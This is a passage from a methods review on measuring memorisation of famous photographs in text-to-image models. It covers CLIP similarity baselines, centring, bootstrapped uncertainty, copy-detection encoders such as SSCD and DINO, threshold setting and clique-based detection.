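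Photographs also differ in their baseline similarity to unrelated images. Levi and Gilboa found that an image's average similarity to a whole collection is almost exactly proportional to its cosine with the collection's mean. For MSCOCO photographs and ViT-B/32, the factor is about 0.68. (The paper's main text gives the inverse, 1.461, and its appendix notes the reversal.) A photograph whose cosine with the mean is 0.80 would have an average similarity of 0.55 to unrelated images, compared with 0.38 for one whose cosine is 0.55. Common scenes tend to lie closer to the mean than pictures of distinctive people or objects.

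Levi and Gilboa also compared real MSCOCO photographs with images that two early text-to-image models, GLIDE and unCLIP, generated from MSCOCO captions. The generated images, especially GLIDE's, were more similar to each other on average than the real photographs were. Generated images may therefore score higher than real ones against an unrelated photograph, which is a reason to use both generated images and real photographs as controls.

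Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's image-to-image scores can be trusted, because its training compared images only with texts. *Cross the Gap* (2025) tested this on photographs of dogs and cats, using only those that CLIP ViT-B/32 matched to the correct caption, "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". The similarity scores of dog–dog pairs still overlapped with those of dog–cat pairs, which the paper interprets as a sign that the image-to-image scores are misaligned.

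In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) reply that a dog and a cat on the same sofa do have something in common. On a similar test, which used an image as the query to search for images of the same animal, CLIP ViT-B/16 had a precision score of 87.1. DINOv2 and DINOv3, encoders trained on images without captions, scored lower, at 81.8 and 84.3. CLIP's kind of training is therefore unlikely to cause the overlap.

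Herzog and Wang's explanation seems more convincing, but it does not make the scores easier to use here. A cosine combines every feature the encoder captures, including ones that have little to do with a particular photograph. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) broke CLIP embeddings down into weighted lists of words. One image's list included "blackandwhite bw", and another's included the words on a sign in the picture. A generated image may therefore score as more similar to *Migrant Mother* merely because it is black and white, and a book cover among the Google results may score as less similar because of its printed title.

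### Subtracting a mean vector

Researchers can remove much of the cone effect by *centring* the embeddings. They compute the mean embedding μ of a large background collection, subtract it from every embedding u, and scale the result back to length 1:

u′ = (u − μ) / |u − μ|

Bhalla and colleagues centred embeddings from OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP, using the mean of MSCOCO images, after finding that the cosines between pairs of these images were concentrated at positive values. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centring DINOv2 embeddings reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.298 to −0.001.

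A simple approximation shows what centring would do to the 2025 study's scores. Let b be the average cosine between two background images, which for a large collection equals |μ|². If two images u and v have a typical relation to the mean, then u · μ and v · μ are both about b. The dot product of u − μ and v − μ is then cos(u, v) − b, and each of these vectors has a squared length of 1 − b. The centred cosine is therefore

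cos(u′, v′) ≈ (cos(u, v) − b) / (1 − b)

The next table applies this to the description prompts, with b = 0.47 from Liang and colleagues. The last row uses the two centred scores to recalculate the cosine with the centre.

| Score | Stable Diffusion 3.5: original / centred | Google: original / centred |
|---|---|---|
| Icon similarity | 0.735 / 0.50 | 0.754 / 0.54 |
| In-group similarity | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.42 |
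| Photograph to centre | 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.82 |

Icon similarity remains nearly the same for the two sources, but the gap between their centres doubles, from 0.12 to 0.25. The original cosines with the centre understated this gap because they also have a high baseline. Fifty unrelated everyday photographs would have an icon similarity and an in-group similarity of about 0.47, and their centre would have a cosine of about 0.68 with the famous photograph. A cosine of 0.78 is only about 0.10 above that baseline.

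The centred values are only approximate, because they depend on b, on an encoder that the study does not identify, and on the assumption that the images have a typical relation to the mean. Someone with the original embeddings could centre them directly.

The mean subtracted from the embeddings should come from a background collection, not from the group under study. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) proves that if subtracting a group's own mean from its N embeddings leaves vectors of equal length, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(N − 1). For 50 images this is about −0.02, whether they are near-copies of *Afghan Girl* or unrelated pictures. Abrahao withdrew some earlier findings about language models because they relied on an average of this kind. The near-zero average in *Ablating Archetypes* is likewise largely a result of arithmetic and does not show that the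 centred embeddings point equally in all directions.

A good background set for the 26 photographs would be several thousand press photographs from the same decades, including black-and-white ones. Subtracting their mean embedding removes part of what press photographs have in common. Subtracting the mean of colourful holiday pictures would leave those shared features in place, and a generated image could then score as more similar just by looking like old news photography. The researcher should subtract the same mean from the photograph, the generated images, the controls and the Google results.

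Centring changes the scale but does not necessarily improve CLIP's embeddings. Levi and Gilboa shifted the image embeddings towards and away from the origin and measured how well CLIP matched images to captions. CLIP's training loss was lowest close to the original position. They argue that this offset from the origin is useful because it lets the encoder place common or ambiguous images near the mean. Subtracting the mean removes some of this information, so it is best to report both the original and the centred scores.

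### How uncertain the averages are

Van Noord and Garcia report their averages without any measure of uncertainty. For conclusions about famous photographs in general, their sample size is 26, the number of groups. Each model and wording has 1,300 generated images and 31,850 pairs of images within groups, but treating these as independent samples would overstate the precision. All 50 images in a group depend on the same photograph and prompt, and pairs are even less independent because each image belongs to 49 of them.

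Suppose, as an invented example, that icon similarity varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average is then 0.10/√26, or about 0.02, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.04. If a researcher treated the 1,300 images as independent, with a similar spread, the interval would be narrower than ±0.006. The difference of 0.019 between Google and Stable Diffusion 3.5 would then look reliable, even though it might easily be due to which photographs are on the list.

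*Bootstrapping* estimates the uncertainty without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve:

1. Draw 26 photographs at random from the list, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the generated and reference images that belong to each photograph drawn.
3. Compute the scores for each photograph, including the cosine with the group's centre, and average them over the 26 draws.
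4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

To compare two sources, the researcher should subtract one score from the other for each photograph and resample the 26 differences. Some photographs will score high with both sources, and subtraction removes that shared variation. If the differences between Google and Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95 per cent interval for the average difference would run from about −0.03 to 0.07. That would not show that the two are equally similar to the photographs, since it would also be compatible with Google scoring clearly higher.

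Any one photograph is missing from about 36 per cent of the resamples. If the results vary widely depending on whether Rosenthal's picture is included, the average depends heavily on that picture, and the researcher should say so.

The random seeds also add uncertainty, but usually less. If icon similarity has a standard deviation of 0.06 within a group, 50 images are enough to estimate the group's average to within about 0.02. Researchers who resample images as well as photographs should exclude pairs made up of the same image drawn twice when they compute in-group similarity, because those pairs have a cosine of 1.

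Even a correct interval may be too narrow, because the 26 photographs are not all independent. Two show soldiers raising flags in 1945, and two show the attacks of 11 September 2001. The list is also not a random sample of the world's famous photographs, and resampling cannot correct for its American and Western emphasis. It therefore helps to publish the cosine with the centre and the highest single similarity for every photograph. With only 26 rows, readers can see whether an average reflects most of the photographs or just a few.

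## Choosing an encoder and a threshold for a match

Van Noord and Garcia measured similarity with CLIP, but other encoders can rank the same images quite differently. After choosing an encoder, a researcher must decide how high a score has to be to count as a match. Either choice can determine whether a photograph is classified as copied.

### What each encoder learns to treat as similar

Each step of CLIP's training adjusts the network on a batch of captioned images, moving each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. Two different photographs of Marines raising a flag could easily have the same caption, so this training does little to separate their embeddings.

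Meta trained the DINO encoder without captions. A "student" network receives small crops of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives larger crops of the same image. DINO therefore produces similar embeddings for different parts and altered versions of one image. It also tends to place similar objects close together, since crops of two different dogs often look alike.

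SSCD comes from content moderation, where a platform has to recognise a picture that moderators have already judged, even after someone has cropped it or taken a screenshot. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, trained it on pairs of altered versions of the same image. For a version i and its partner j, the training loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

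Here s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all the other images in the batch. The loss is small only if an image is much more similar to its partner than to any other image in the batch. If the batch contains another photograph of the same hilltop, training pushes its embedding away, whereas CLIP's training would let the two embeddings stay close.

The alterations include flips, crops, blur and sometimes added text or emoji. They also include colour changes and conversion to greyscale, so SSCD should tolerate a colourised version of Rosenthal's photograph. In a small share of cases, the software also blends two images or pastes a rectangle from one into another to imitate partial copies.

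Another term in the loss pushes each embedding away from the nearest embedding that comes from a different source image. In a preliminary experiment, increasing the weight of this term made copy detection more accurate but made the embeddings less useful for classifying ImageNet photographs. Spreading the embeddings out makes individual pictures easier to identify, but it also separates pictures of the same subject.

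Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. By this definition, a frame from Bill Genaust's film of the flag-raising is not a copy of Rosenthal's photograph, even if the two look alike. SSCD might still give the pair a high score, so the pair is a good test of any threshold.

### Comparing ten encoders

Somepalli and colleagues tested ten encoders on ten image collections. Five were existing collections for tasks such as finding other photographs of the same building. They made the other five by copying part of one image into another or by having a diffusion model fill in the erased part of an image.

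The table gives the mean average precision of CLIP, SSCD and a version of DINO that compares parts of images. Each encoder ranks the collection by similarity to each query image, and the score is 100 if all the true matches come first for every query.

| What the encoder had to find | CLIP | SSCD | DINO, by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Paris landmark | 68.9 | 45.8 | 45.4 |
| The same Oxford landmark | 39.9 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
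| The same toy or other object in a new place | 73.2 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| An object or background pasted into another image | 20.4 | 67.0 | 46.4 |
| A square patch pasted into another image | 59.5 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Half an image, with the other half newly generated | 47.5 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| A small patch, with the other 80 per cent newly generated | 8.8 | 96.1 | 95.9 |

CLIP did better on landmarks because it can match views of a building from different angles. It nearly always missed small copied patches, probably because the other 80 per cent of the image, which is new, determines what the picture is about. SSCD found almost all of these copies.

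The comparison may favour SSCD somewhat, because SSCD was trained with pasted rectangles and on images from ImageNet, the source of three of the five artificial collections. But it also led on the two collections made from other photographs. And training with pasted patches does not guarantee good results. When Somepalli and colleagues gave another encoder, MoCo, extra training of this kind, its average rank worsened from 5.1 to 6.5.

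The average ranks of DINO (4.1), SSCD (4.2) and CLIP (5.4) look fairly similar and don't show these differences. For a study of famous photographs, the type of task is a better guide. CLIP can help establish whether a generated image shows the same subject as the photograph, and SSCD whether it reproduces the same picture. A tourist's photograph of the Marine Corps War Memorial would probably score fairly high against Rosenthal's photograph with CLIP and low with SSCD. The same pattern in a generated image would suggest that it shares the scene without copying the photograph.

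### Why one embedding can miss a partial copy

Both CLIP and SSCD normally summarise a whole image in one embedding, which limits how well they can detect a collage. Suppose a generated image combines the flag from Rosenthal's photograph with the mother from Lange's. A good copy detector should score the collage high against both photographs and score the photographs low against each other, but it can't do both with one embedding per image. If the collage had a cosine of 0.9 with each photograph, it would lie about 26 degrees from both. The photographs could then be at most about 52 degrees apart, so their cosine with each other would be at least 0.62, although they share no content.

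If the embeddings of two photographs are at right angles, a collage of them cannot have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with both. A threshold of 0.75 would therefore miss at least one of the two photographs.

Somepalli and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each embedding into chunks, comparing the corresponding chunks of two images and keeping the highest similarity. Each chunk in DINO mainly represents one small square of the image, so the flag and the mother can each produce a match. The method also found looser matches than SSCD did. For one generated image, SSCD's ten closest results were all identical copies of one training image, which had the same outlines as the generated image. DINO's results were more varied and matched the content more than the exact pixels.

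Patch comparison can also make a test stricter. Nasr and colleagues found that many generated images seemed alike only because they had grey backgrounds. They divided each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles as the distance between the images, so one differing tile was enough to prevent a match. A match under this method therefore covers the whole image. A test for local copying would use the best-matching part instead.

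A slower approach is to give both images to one network that examines them together. In *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2025), such a network scored 88.7 per cent on a standard copy-detection test, compared with 72.6 per cent for a version that reduced each image to a single embedding. Examining images in pairs is impractical for searching billions of training images, but feasible for comparing 50 generated images with one known photograph.

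### Measuring recognition and reuse separately

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic use CLIP to measure recognition and patches to measure reuse. *Recognition* is the share of ten generated images whose CLIP similarity to the original exceeds 0.7. For the images that pass, they then measure *visual reuse*. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches and compare every patch with all the patches of the original, using DINOv3, a newer version of DINO. A patch counts as reused if its best match exceeds 0.6, wherever that match is in the original. Reuse is the average share of such patches, and the combined score is

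combined score = recognition × (1 − reuse)

If eight of ten images pass the CLIP threshold and on average four of their 16 patches count as reused, recognition is 0.8, reuse is 0.25 and the combined score is 0.6. A model with only six passing images and no reused patches would also score 0.6, so a study of copying should report recognition and reuse separately.

To test the reuse measure, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic used 100 still images to make composites with known amounts of copied material. For each amount, they averaged ten comparisons per image. The table shows the means and, for SSCD, the range across the 100 images.

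| Share copied | Visual reuse | SSCD similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.95 (0.94–0.98) |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.63 (0.41–0.71) |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.22 (0.16–0.48) |
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 (0.00–0.11) |

Visual reuse follows the copied share almost exactly. SSCD separates full copies from unrelated pictures just as clearly. But its scores for half copies vary widely, and its average scores for quarter copies are all below 0.5.

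These conditions were unusually easy for the patch measure, because the copied pieces were exact and came from the same grid that the measure uses. A diffusion model might shift, enlarge or relight Rosenthal's flag, so that the copy is no longer exact or aligned with the grid. The pictures without copying were also unrelated to each other. Two separate photographs of a flag against a pale sky might well have some patches with similarity above 0.6, and the test did not measure how many.

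The next table gives the results for their 374 still images.

| Model | Recognition | Visual reuse | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 0.623 | 0.281 | 0.448 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.572 | 0.254 | 0.426 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.535 | 0.165 | 0.447 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.489 | 0.263 | 0.361 |
| Flux Schnell | 0.401 | 0.108 | 0.358 |

Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3 have almost the same combined score, but Imagen 4 evoked more of the originals and reused more of their material. On the 110 works that all five models evoked, reuse was 0.244 for Imagen 4 and 0.170 for Stable Diffusion 3, so the difference is not only due to which works each model evoked. However, the models ran with different guidance scales and numbers of steps, which may explain part of the gap.

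Reuse covers only images that pass the CLIP threshold, so it can miss copied details in other images. If a model put the flag from Rosenthal's photograph into a street scene and the result had a CLIP similarity of 0.65, its patches would be left out. For a test of copying, it makes more sense to compare the patches of every generated image.

### How well the measures agree with people

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs of an original and a generated image. They asked whether the generated image evoked the original and, if so, how much of the original it reused. The CLIP threshold matched the majority judgement on 91 per cent of pairs. People agreed with 94 per cent of its positive results (a precision of 0.94), and it found 95 per cent of the images that people recognised (a recall of 0.95).

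But 80 per cent of the sample consisted of images that the threshold had already classed as recognised. Calling every image recognisable would have given an accuracy of about 79 per cent. The published figures imply roughly these counts:

| | People recognised it | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP above 0.7 | 752 | 48 |
| CLIP at or below 0.7 | 40 | 160 |

One in five images below the threshold still evoked the original. Across the five models, only about 52 per cent of the generated images passed the threshold, compared with 80 per cent of the sample. Adjusting the sample counts to match the 52 per cent share leaves precision at 0.94 but lowers recall to about 0.84, which means the threshold misses about 16 per cent of recognisable images.

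The patch measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings of reuse. Agreement was strong for images with high reuse (0.84) but weak in the middle range (0.35), where many partial copies would fall. Images with patch scores in that range need checking by eye.

It is also doubtful whether a threshold of 0.7 would work as well for news photographs. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic chose it by comparing the similarity between reference images of the same work, which averaged 0.85, with the similarity between images of different works, which averaged 0.47. The threshold accepted 96 per cent of the same-work pairs and fewer than 1 per cent of the others. Each still image has only one reference, so the same-work pairs presumably came from films and series. They had also already removed images with an average similarity below 0.7 from the reference sets, which would make the two groups look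 easier to separate.

The non-matching pairs showed different works, often with different subjects. Pictures of the same type of scene are harder to tell apart. Two random indoor scenes have an average similarity of about 0.74 with this encoder, so many ordinary pictures of meetings might count as matches for *Situation Room*.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Pixel distances have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures of animals and vehicles, and generated about a million images. When they counted any image within 0.05 of a training image as a copy, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes.

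A single distance cut-off can't always separate copies from other images. One generated picture of a sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy, because many other skies were about as close. Another generated image was a copy even though it was slightly farther from its nearest training image, at 0.07. Almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away.

They therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest ones:

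scaled distance = d(nearest) / (0.5 × average d(50 nearest))

If the sky image's 50 neighbours were on average 0.065 away, its scaled distance would be 0.06 divided by half that average, or about 1.8. If the other image's neighbours were on average 0.2 away, its scaled distance would be 0.07 / 0.1, or 0.7. With this method, Nasr and colleagues identified 1,280 copied training images, about 2.5 per cent of the collection.

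This scaling can fail for famous photographs. If the training data contains a thousand copies of Rosenthal's photograph, the 50 nearest neighbours of a generated copy will all be that photograph. The distance to the nearest one is then hardly smaller than the average distance to all 50, so the copy scores about the same as an ordinary image of a blue sky. Researchers need to remove duplicates of the photograph before choosing the neighbours.

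Pizzi and colleagues apply a similar correction to embeddings by subtracting an image's similarity to its closest matches in a background collection:

adjusted similarity = s(image, photograph) − β × average s(image, nearest background images)

The number β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 1, an image that scores 0.55 against the photograph gets a corrected score of 0.10 if it scores 0.45 against its background neighbours, and 0.40 if it scores 0.15 against them. The correction improved copy detection, but it can miss copies of pictures that resemble the background collection, so that collection must not contain the famous photograph.

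Another baseline is the similarity of real images to each other. Somepalli and colleagues compared generated faces with their closest training images, and training faces with each other. A model trained on only 300 faces produced images much closer to the training data than the training faces were to one another. For a model trained on the full collection, the two sets of scores largely overlapped, so that model was not generally copying.

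The baseline similarity score varies by subject. In one study, researchers used a model trained on ImageNet to generate 1,000 images for each of 100 ImageNet categories. Categories whose real photographs resembled each other more also had higher maximum scores for generated images, with a correlation of 0.6. Theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas scored highest, while sea lions and shopping carts were among the lowest. No score exceeded 0.65, and the closest pairs were very similar but not copies. A head against a plain background, like Korda's portrait of Che Guevara, may therefore need a higher threshold than a crowded scene.

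In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) found the most similar other work in the same style for each of 2,500 human artworks and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these similarities. If generated images resembled human works only as much as human works resemble each other, about 25 of the 2,500 images from each model would exceed the threshold by chance. With CLIP, no image from Stable Diffusion or the earlier Latent Diffusion did. Two other measures flagged seven Latent Diffusion images in total, and all seven showed different subjects from the matched paintings.

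Mukherjee and Chang take this as evidence against systematic memorisation. But if the false-positive rate were really 1 per cent, finding no matches among 2,500 images would be almost impossible. More likely, generated images tend to be further from human works than those works are from each other, which would make the threshold too strict for them. The human works may also include several versions of one composition, which would raise the threshold further. Images generated from control prompts are a better basis for a threshold because they share the model's general style.

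### SSCD cut-offs and the 1.88 per cent result

Researchers have used several SSCD thresholds for different purposes. Somepalli and colleagues used 0.5 to find possible copies by Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 1.88 per cent of the generated images scored higher.

That share may differ from the true copying rate. The researchers saw "a significant amount of copying" among the roughly 170 images in this group but did not report how many were copies. The group includes partial copies, in which only the background comes from a training image. The share could be too high if some matches are false, or too low because SSCD can miss small copied parts and the search covered little of the training data.

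The LAION captions used as prompts may also have raised the figure, because some contained phrases that the model links to particular images. For example, prompts ending in "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa from the training data about 20 per cent of the time. The 1.88 per cent therefore does not estimate how often ordinary users receive copies, let alone how often a model reproduces famous photographs.

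Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) used a stricter cut-off of 0.7 in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, which tests ways to suppress memorised images. They started with 500 prompts that Webster had linked to memorisation and kept only those whose images scored above this cut-off, because weakly memorised images lower the average score and make any suppression method look more successful.

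That is a good reason to use 0.7 to select clear cases, but not to count all copies. Zhao and colleagues note that many of Webster's examples score low, especially template copies, which reproduce all but one region of an image. Even after selection, template copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0 averaged only 0.735, compared with 0.875 for full copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the controlled overlap test, a cut-off of 0.7 would also have excluded nearly all the half copies.

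The developers of SSCD recommend a threshold of 0.75, according to *MONET* (2026), which describes a large training collection and used this value to remove duplicates. At that threshold, 90 per cent of the matches in a standard test were correct. The team also checked random pairs by eye in steps of 0.05. Different images could still score highly. Two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations printed on them scored 0.91. That match may be a mistake for someone removing duplicates, but someone looking for a copied portrait would want to find it.

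A threshold's precision, the share of its matches that are copies, depends on how common copies are. Suppose 13 of 1,300 generated images are copies, and a threshold finds ten of them but also flags 1 per cent of the other images. That adds about 13 false matches, so fewer than half of its matches would be right. The same threshold would have much higher precision in a collection where half the images were copies.

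### Combined detectors

Different encoders capture different features, so it seems natural to combine them. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses image-patch features, CLIP embeddings and texture features. A small network merges these into one embedding per image. The detector counts an image as a copy of another if their cosine similarity is above 0.938, and it uses a further threshold to separate near-identical copies from copies of style.

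The test set had about 1,000 pairs without copying, 200 style copies and only 25 near-identical copies. Even if the detector found all 25, its true miss rate could exceed 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.938 because it gave the highest accuracy on their in-house test set, so good results on the same pairs don't show how it would perform on new ones. Labelling every pair "not a copy" would be about 82 per cent accurate.

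The paper describes the detector as stable when someone alters an image, but one of its own examples contradicts this. A generated image scored 0.974 against the training image it had copied. After ten separate alterations to the generated image, such as adding noise or flipping it, seven of the ten scores fell below the 0.938 threshold, so the detector would have missed the copy in those seven cases. The score dropped to 0.886 after a horizontal flip and to 0.748 after covering a tenth of the image.

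SSCD did no better in this example. Its score was 0.680 before any alteration, and eight of the ten alterations lowered it to less than 0.5. One pair is too little to compare the two detectors, but it shows why a test needs altered copies as well as unaltered ones. Combining features may still help if researchers set the threshold on enough copies and check it on others.

### Setting a threshold from controls and labelled pairs

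For a small set of famous photographs, researchers can build a suitable test themselves:

1. Define a match before computing any scores. Use SSCD for copies of the whole picture and patch comparison for copied parts, and keep CLIP as a measure of shared subject.
2. Make known copies of each photograph by cropping, flipping, colourising and compressing it, and by pasting parts of it into other pictures. Add real memorised images, such as those on Webster's list, because a model's copies may contain errors that ordinary editing does not produce.
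3. Collect difficult non-copies. For Rosenthal's photograph, these could include frames from Genaust's film, pictures of the bronze memorial and Khaldei's photograph from the Reichstag.
4. Generate images from control prompts for similar scenes, with the same model and settings, and compare them with the famous photograph.
5. Have at least two people label the pairs as full copies, partial copies or non-copies without seeing the scores.
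6. Divide the photographs into two groups. Set the threshold on one group, then test it on the other without changing it.

Dividing by photograph matters because 50 images of the Iwo Jima flag are not 50 independent tests. The threshold must also be tested again for each kind of model. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) set their cut-offs on a calibration set and kept them fixed for the final test. Their detector, which examines how a model responds to small changes during generation, found 90 per cent of the memorised images from a standard diffusion model, but only 40 per cent with rectified flow, the related method that Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses.

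Researchers who use the highest score among 50 images need a stricter threshold than those who score a single image. If 1 per cent of control images exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 50 unmemorised images does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The simplest remedy is to generate 50 images for each of 100 control prompts, record the highest score for each prompt, and set the threshold so that only five of these 100 scores exceed it. About one of the 26 photographs would still pass by chance, so a single match needs to be checked by eye.

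A ranking test is not enough to choose this threshold. As the supplement to *Tracing Copied Pixels* (2025) explains, mean average precision ranks the results separately for each query. An encoder can therefore score 100 even if true copies have a similarity of 0.9 for one photograph and 0.4 for another.

If there are too few labelled pairs to set a separate threshold for each photograph, researchers can put the scores on a common scale. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) does this in a study of tools that stop models from imitating an artist's style. It rescales each artwork's score between the similarity a model reaches without having learned from the artwork and the similarity it reaches after learning from it. Five raters then set thresholds that apply to all the artworks. A similar scale for photographs would be

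r = (S − c) / (k − c)

The relative score r = (S − c)/(k − c) compares a generated image's score S with c, the typical score of the controls, and k, the typical score of known copies. An image with an SSCD score of 0.45 has r = 0.5 if c is 0.05 and k is 0.85, but r = 0.2 if c is 0.35 and k is still 0.85.

For some photographs, the scores of known copies and difficult non-copies will overlap. The researcher should report generated images that score in the overlapping range as unclear and judge them individually, because a higher threshold would miss more copies and a lower one would produce more false matches.

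## What high similarity within a group shows

If 50 seeds give almost the same picture, the starting noise has made hardly any difference, and the model may be returning a stored image. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* that images from a memorised prompt converge on one picture whatever the starting noise. With ordinary prompts, the noise affects the finished image, so different prompts run from the same noise often share a layout and colours.

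Van Noord and Garcia reason that a very influential photograph should produce images close to the original and to each other. But they measured both with CLIP, so high similarity within a group directly shows only that the images vary little in subject matter. Different pictures of one narrow subject can score very high. Chest X-rays, for example, have an average similarity of 0.94 with one version of CLIP. Van Noord and Garcia suggest that strong guidance may have made their images uniform, or that the model had found one consistent way to picture each prompt.

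### Other causes of uniform images

The simplest explanation for high similarity, other than copying, is that the prompt is specific. "Astronaut Buzz Aldrin on the moon" fixes the person, the spacesuit, the grey ground and probably the black sky, so 50 images can share all of these without copying anything. In the 2025 study, in-group similarity was slightly higher for descriptions than for names with both models, as expected if more specific prompts produce more similar images. Control prompts with the same amount of detail show how much similarity to expect from the wording alone.

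Stereotypes can also produce high similarity within a group. Fifty images can share an age, a style of dress and a setting even if no two show the same person. Besides the results for "migrant" and "tank", van Noord and Garcia report that the images for *Holocaust Survivors* showed elderly people in modern coats, and that those for *Accidental Napalm* showed a soldier instead of the girl. When a prompt did not specify the subject's gender, the model usually generated men. To test for a stereotype, a researcher can put the suspect word into unrelated prompts and see whether the same kind of person appears.

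An unfamiliar phrase may also produce a *default image*, a picture that a model returns for many unrelated prompts. For *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues gave Midjourney 130 prompts likely to be unfamiliar, such as rare names, misspelt words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They sorted the 520 resulting images by eye and found ten recurring pictures, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

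They then looked for the same effect in 757,728 images from Midjourney users. They grouped images with very similar CLIP embeddings and discarded every group in which at least half of the prompts shared a word or the prompts had similar meanings. The remaining groups contained near-identical pictures from unrelated prompts.

The title "Guerrillero Heroico" could be unfamiliar in this way to a model trained mostly on English captions. A researcher can check by comparing the group's most typical image with images generated from misspelt titles and invented names. If those prompts produce the same picture, it is probably a default and not a response to the title. Memorisation is still possible, because Simonen and colleagues think memorised training images may contribute to the defaults. Midjourney also returned several different defaults for some prompts, so defaults don't always make a group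 uniform.

Strong guidance, distillation and preference tuning also reduce variety. Low variety can make a model's output look unusually close to its training data, as Majhi and Bagchi demonstrate with random points in place of images. They drew 200 "training" points and 200 comparison points from the same ten-dimensional bell curve. To imitate a low-variety model, they then drew points from a narrower curve with the same centre, without using either set. These points were on average 1.77 from the nearest training point, compared with 2.14 for the comparison points.

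This difference did not show that the model had copied, although an established test for copying counted it as overwhelming evidence. The model's points were just as close to points outside the training set, because points near the middle of a cloud are close to everything in it. Similarly, a group of typical-looking press photographs might score high against Rosenthal's picture and just as high against many others. It therefore helps to also compare the group with ordinary photographs of similar scenes.

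### Reading the two scores together

Icon similarity and in-group similarity can each be high or low relative to control prompts, so there are four combinations. Van Noord and Garcia publish in-group similarity only as an average for each wording, so the examples in the table are based on their descriptions of the images and on the attribution scores.

| Icon similarity | In-group similarity | Possible explanations | Example |
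|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model reproduces the photograph, or the prompt describes its subject closely | *A Man on the Moon*, whose generated images consistently resemble the original |
| Low | High | A stereotype, a default image or a copy of some other picture | *Migrant Mother* from its title |
| High | Low | Varied images around the same subject, or several copies among unrelated images | No clear case among the generated images; Google's results for the names come closest |
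| Low | Low | The model has no fixed picture for the phrase | Possibly *Guerrillero Heroico* from its title, though the variety of these images is unknown |

Even two high scores together are ambiguous. Neil Armstrong took several photographs of Buzz Aldrin on the Moon, and NASA has published many similar pictures from later missions, so a model could learn what an astronaut on the Moon looks like from all of them. The influence scores for *A Man on the Moon* were 9 to 13 out of 100, well below the 33 to 60 for Rosenthal's flag photograph. Rosenthal's photograph may be the better candidate for the first row.

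When generated images have low icon similarity but high in-group similarity, the model could still be copying a different picture. Majhi and Bagchi came across this with Stable Diffusion 2. They took 197 prompts known to trigger memorised images, found the training image that belonged to each caption, and generated eight images per prompt. When they compared the generated images with those training images, the model seemed to have memorised none of them.

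Of the 1,576 generated images, 1,184 had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to at least one of the 164 collected training images, but only 40 matched the image with the right caption. Most of the training images were product photographs of flooring, and one group of 65 showed the same room with different floors. The model was copying the room, but the captions were for the wrong version of it.

A famous photograph may closely resemble others from the same shoot. Lange, for example, took several pictures of the same woman and her children on the same day. If the images in a group resemble each other but not the original, a researcher should search the reference collection for the group's typical image before attributing the similarity to a stereotype.

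### Searching for cliques of near-identical images

Nasr and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that repeated output indicates memorisation. For each of 350,000 captions, they generated 500 images, linked every nearly identical pair and looked for the largest *clique*, a set in which every image is linked to every other. If the clique contained at least ten images, they predicted that the model had memorised a picture.

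A single matching pair would be much weaker evidence than a clique of ten, because 500 images form 124,750 pairs. If only one pair in a million matched by chance, about one caption in eight would have a match, or more than 40,000 captions in total. A clique of ten requires 45 matching pairs. This requirement also excludes chains in which each image resembles the next but the first and last look quite different.

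Cliques do not help if images match for a trivial reason. For example, different images with the same plain grey background could form a large clique, so Nasr and colleagues compared images tile by tile.

They ranked the cliques by how similar their images were and compared them with the training data. They could identify 50 memorised images without a single false positive. To recover all 109 copies that they confirmed, they had to accept some false positives, but more than half of their predictions were still right. (Their breakdown of the 109, with 94 copies that met the distance threshold and 13 more found by eye, adds up to only 107.)

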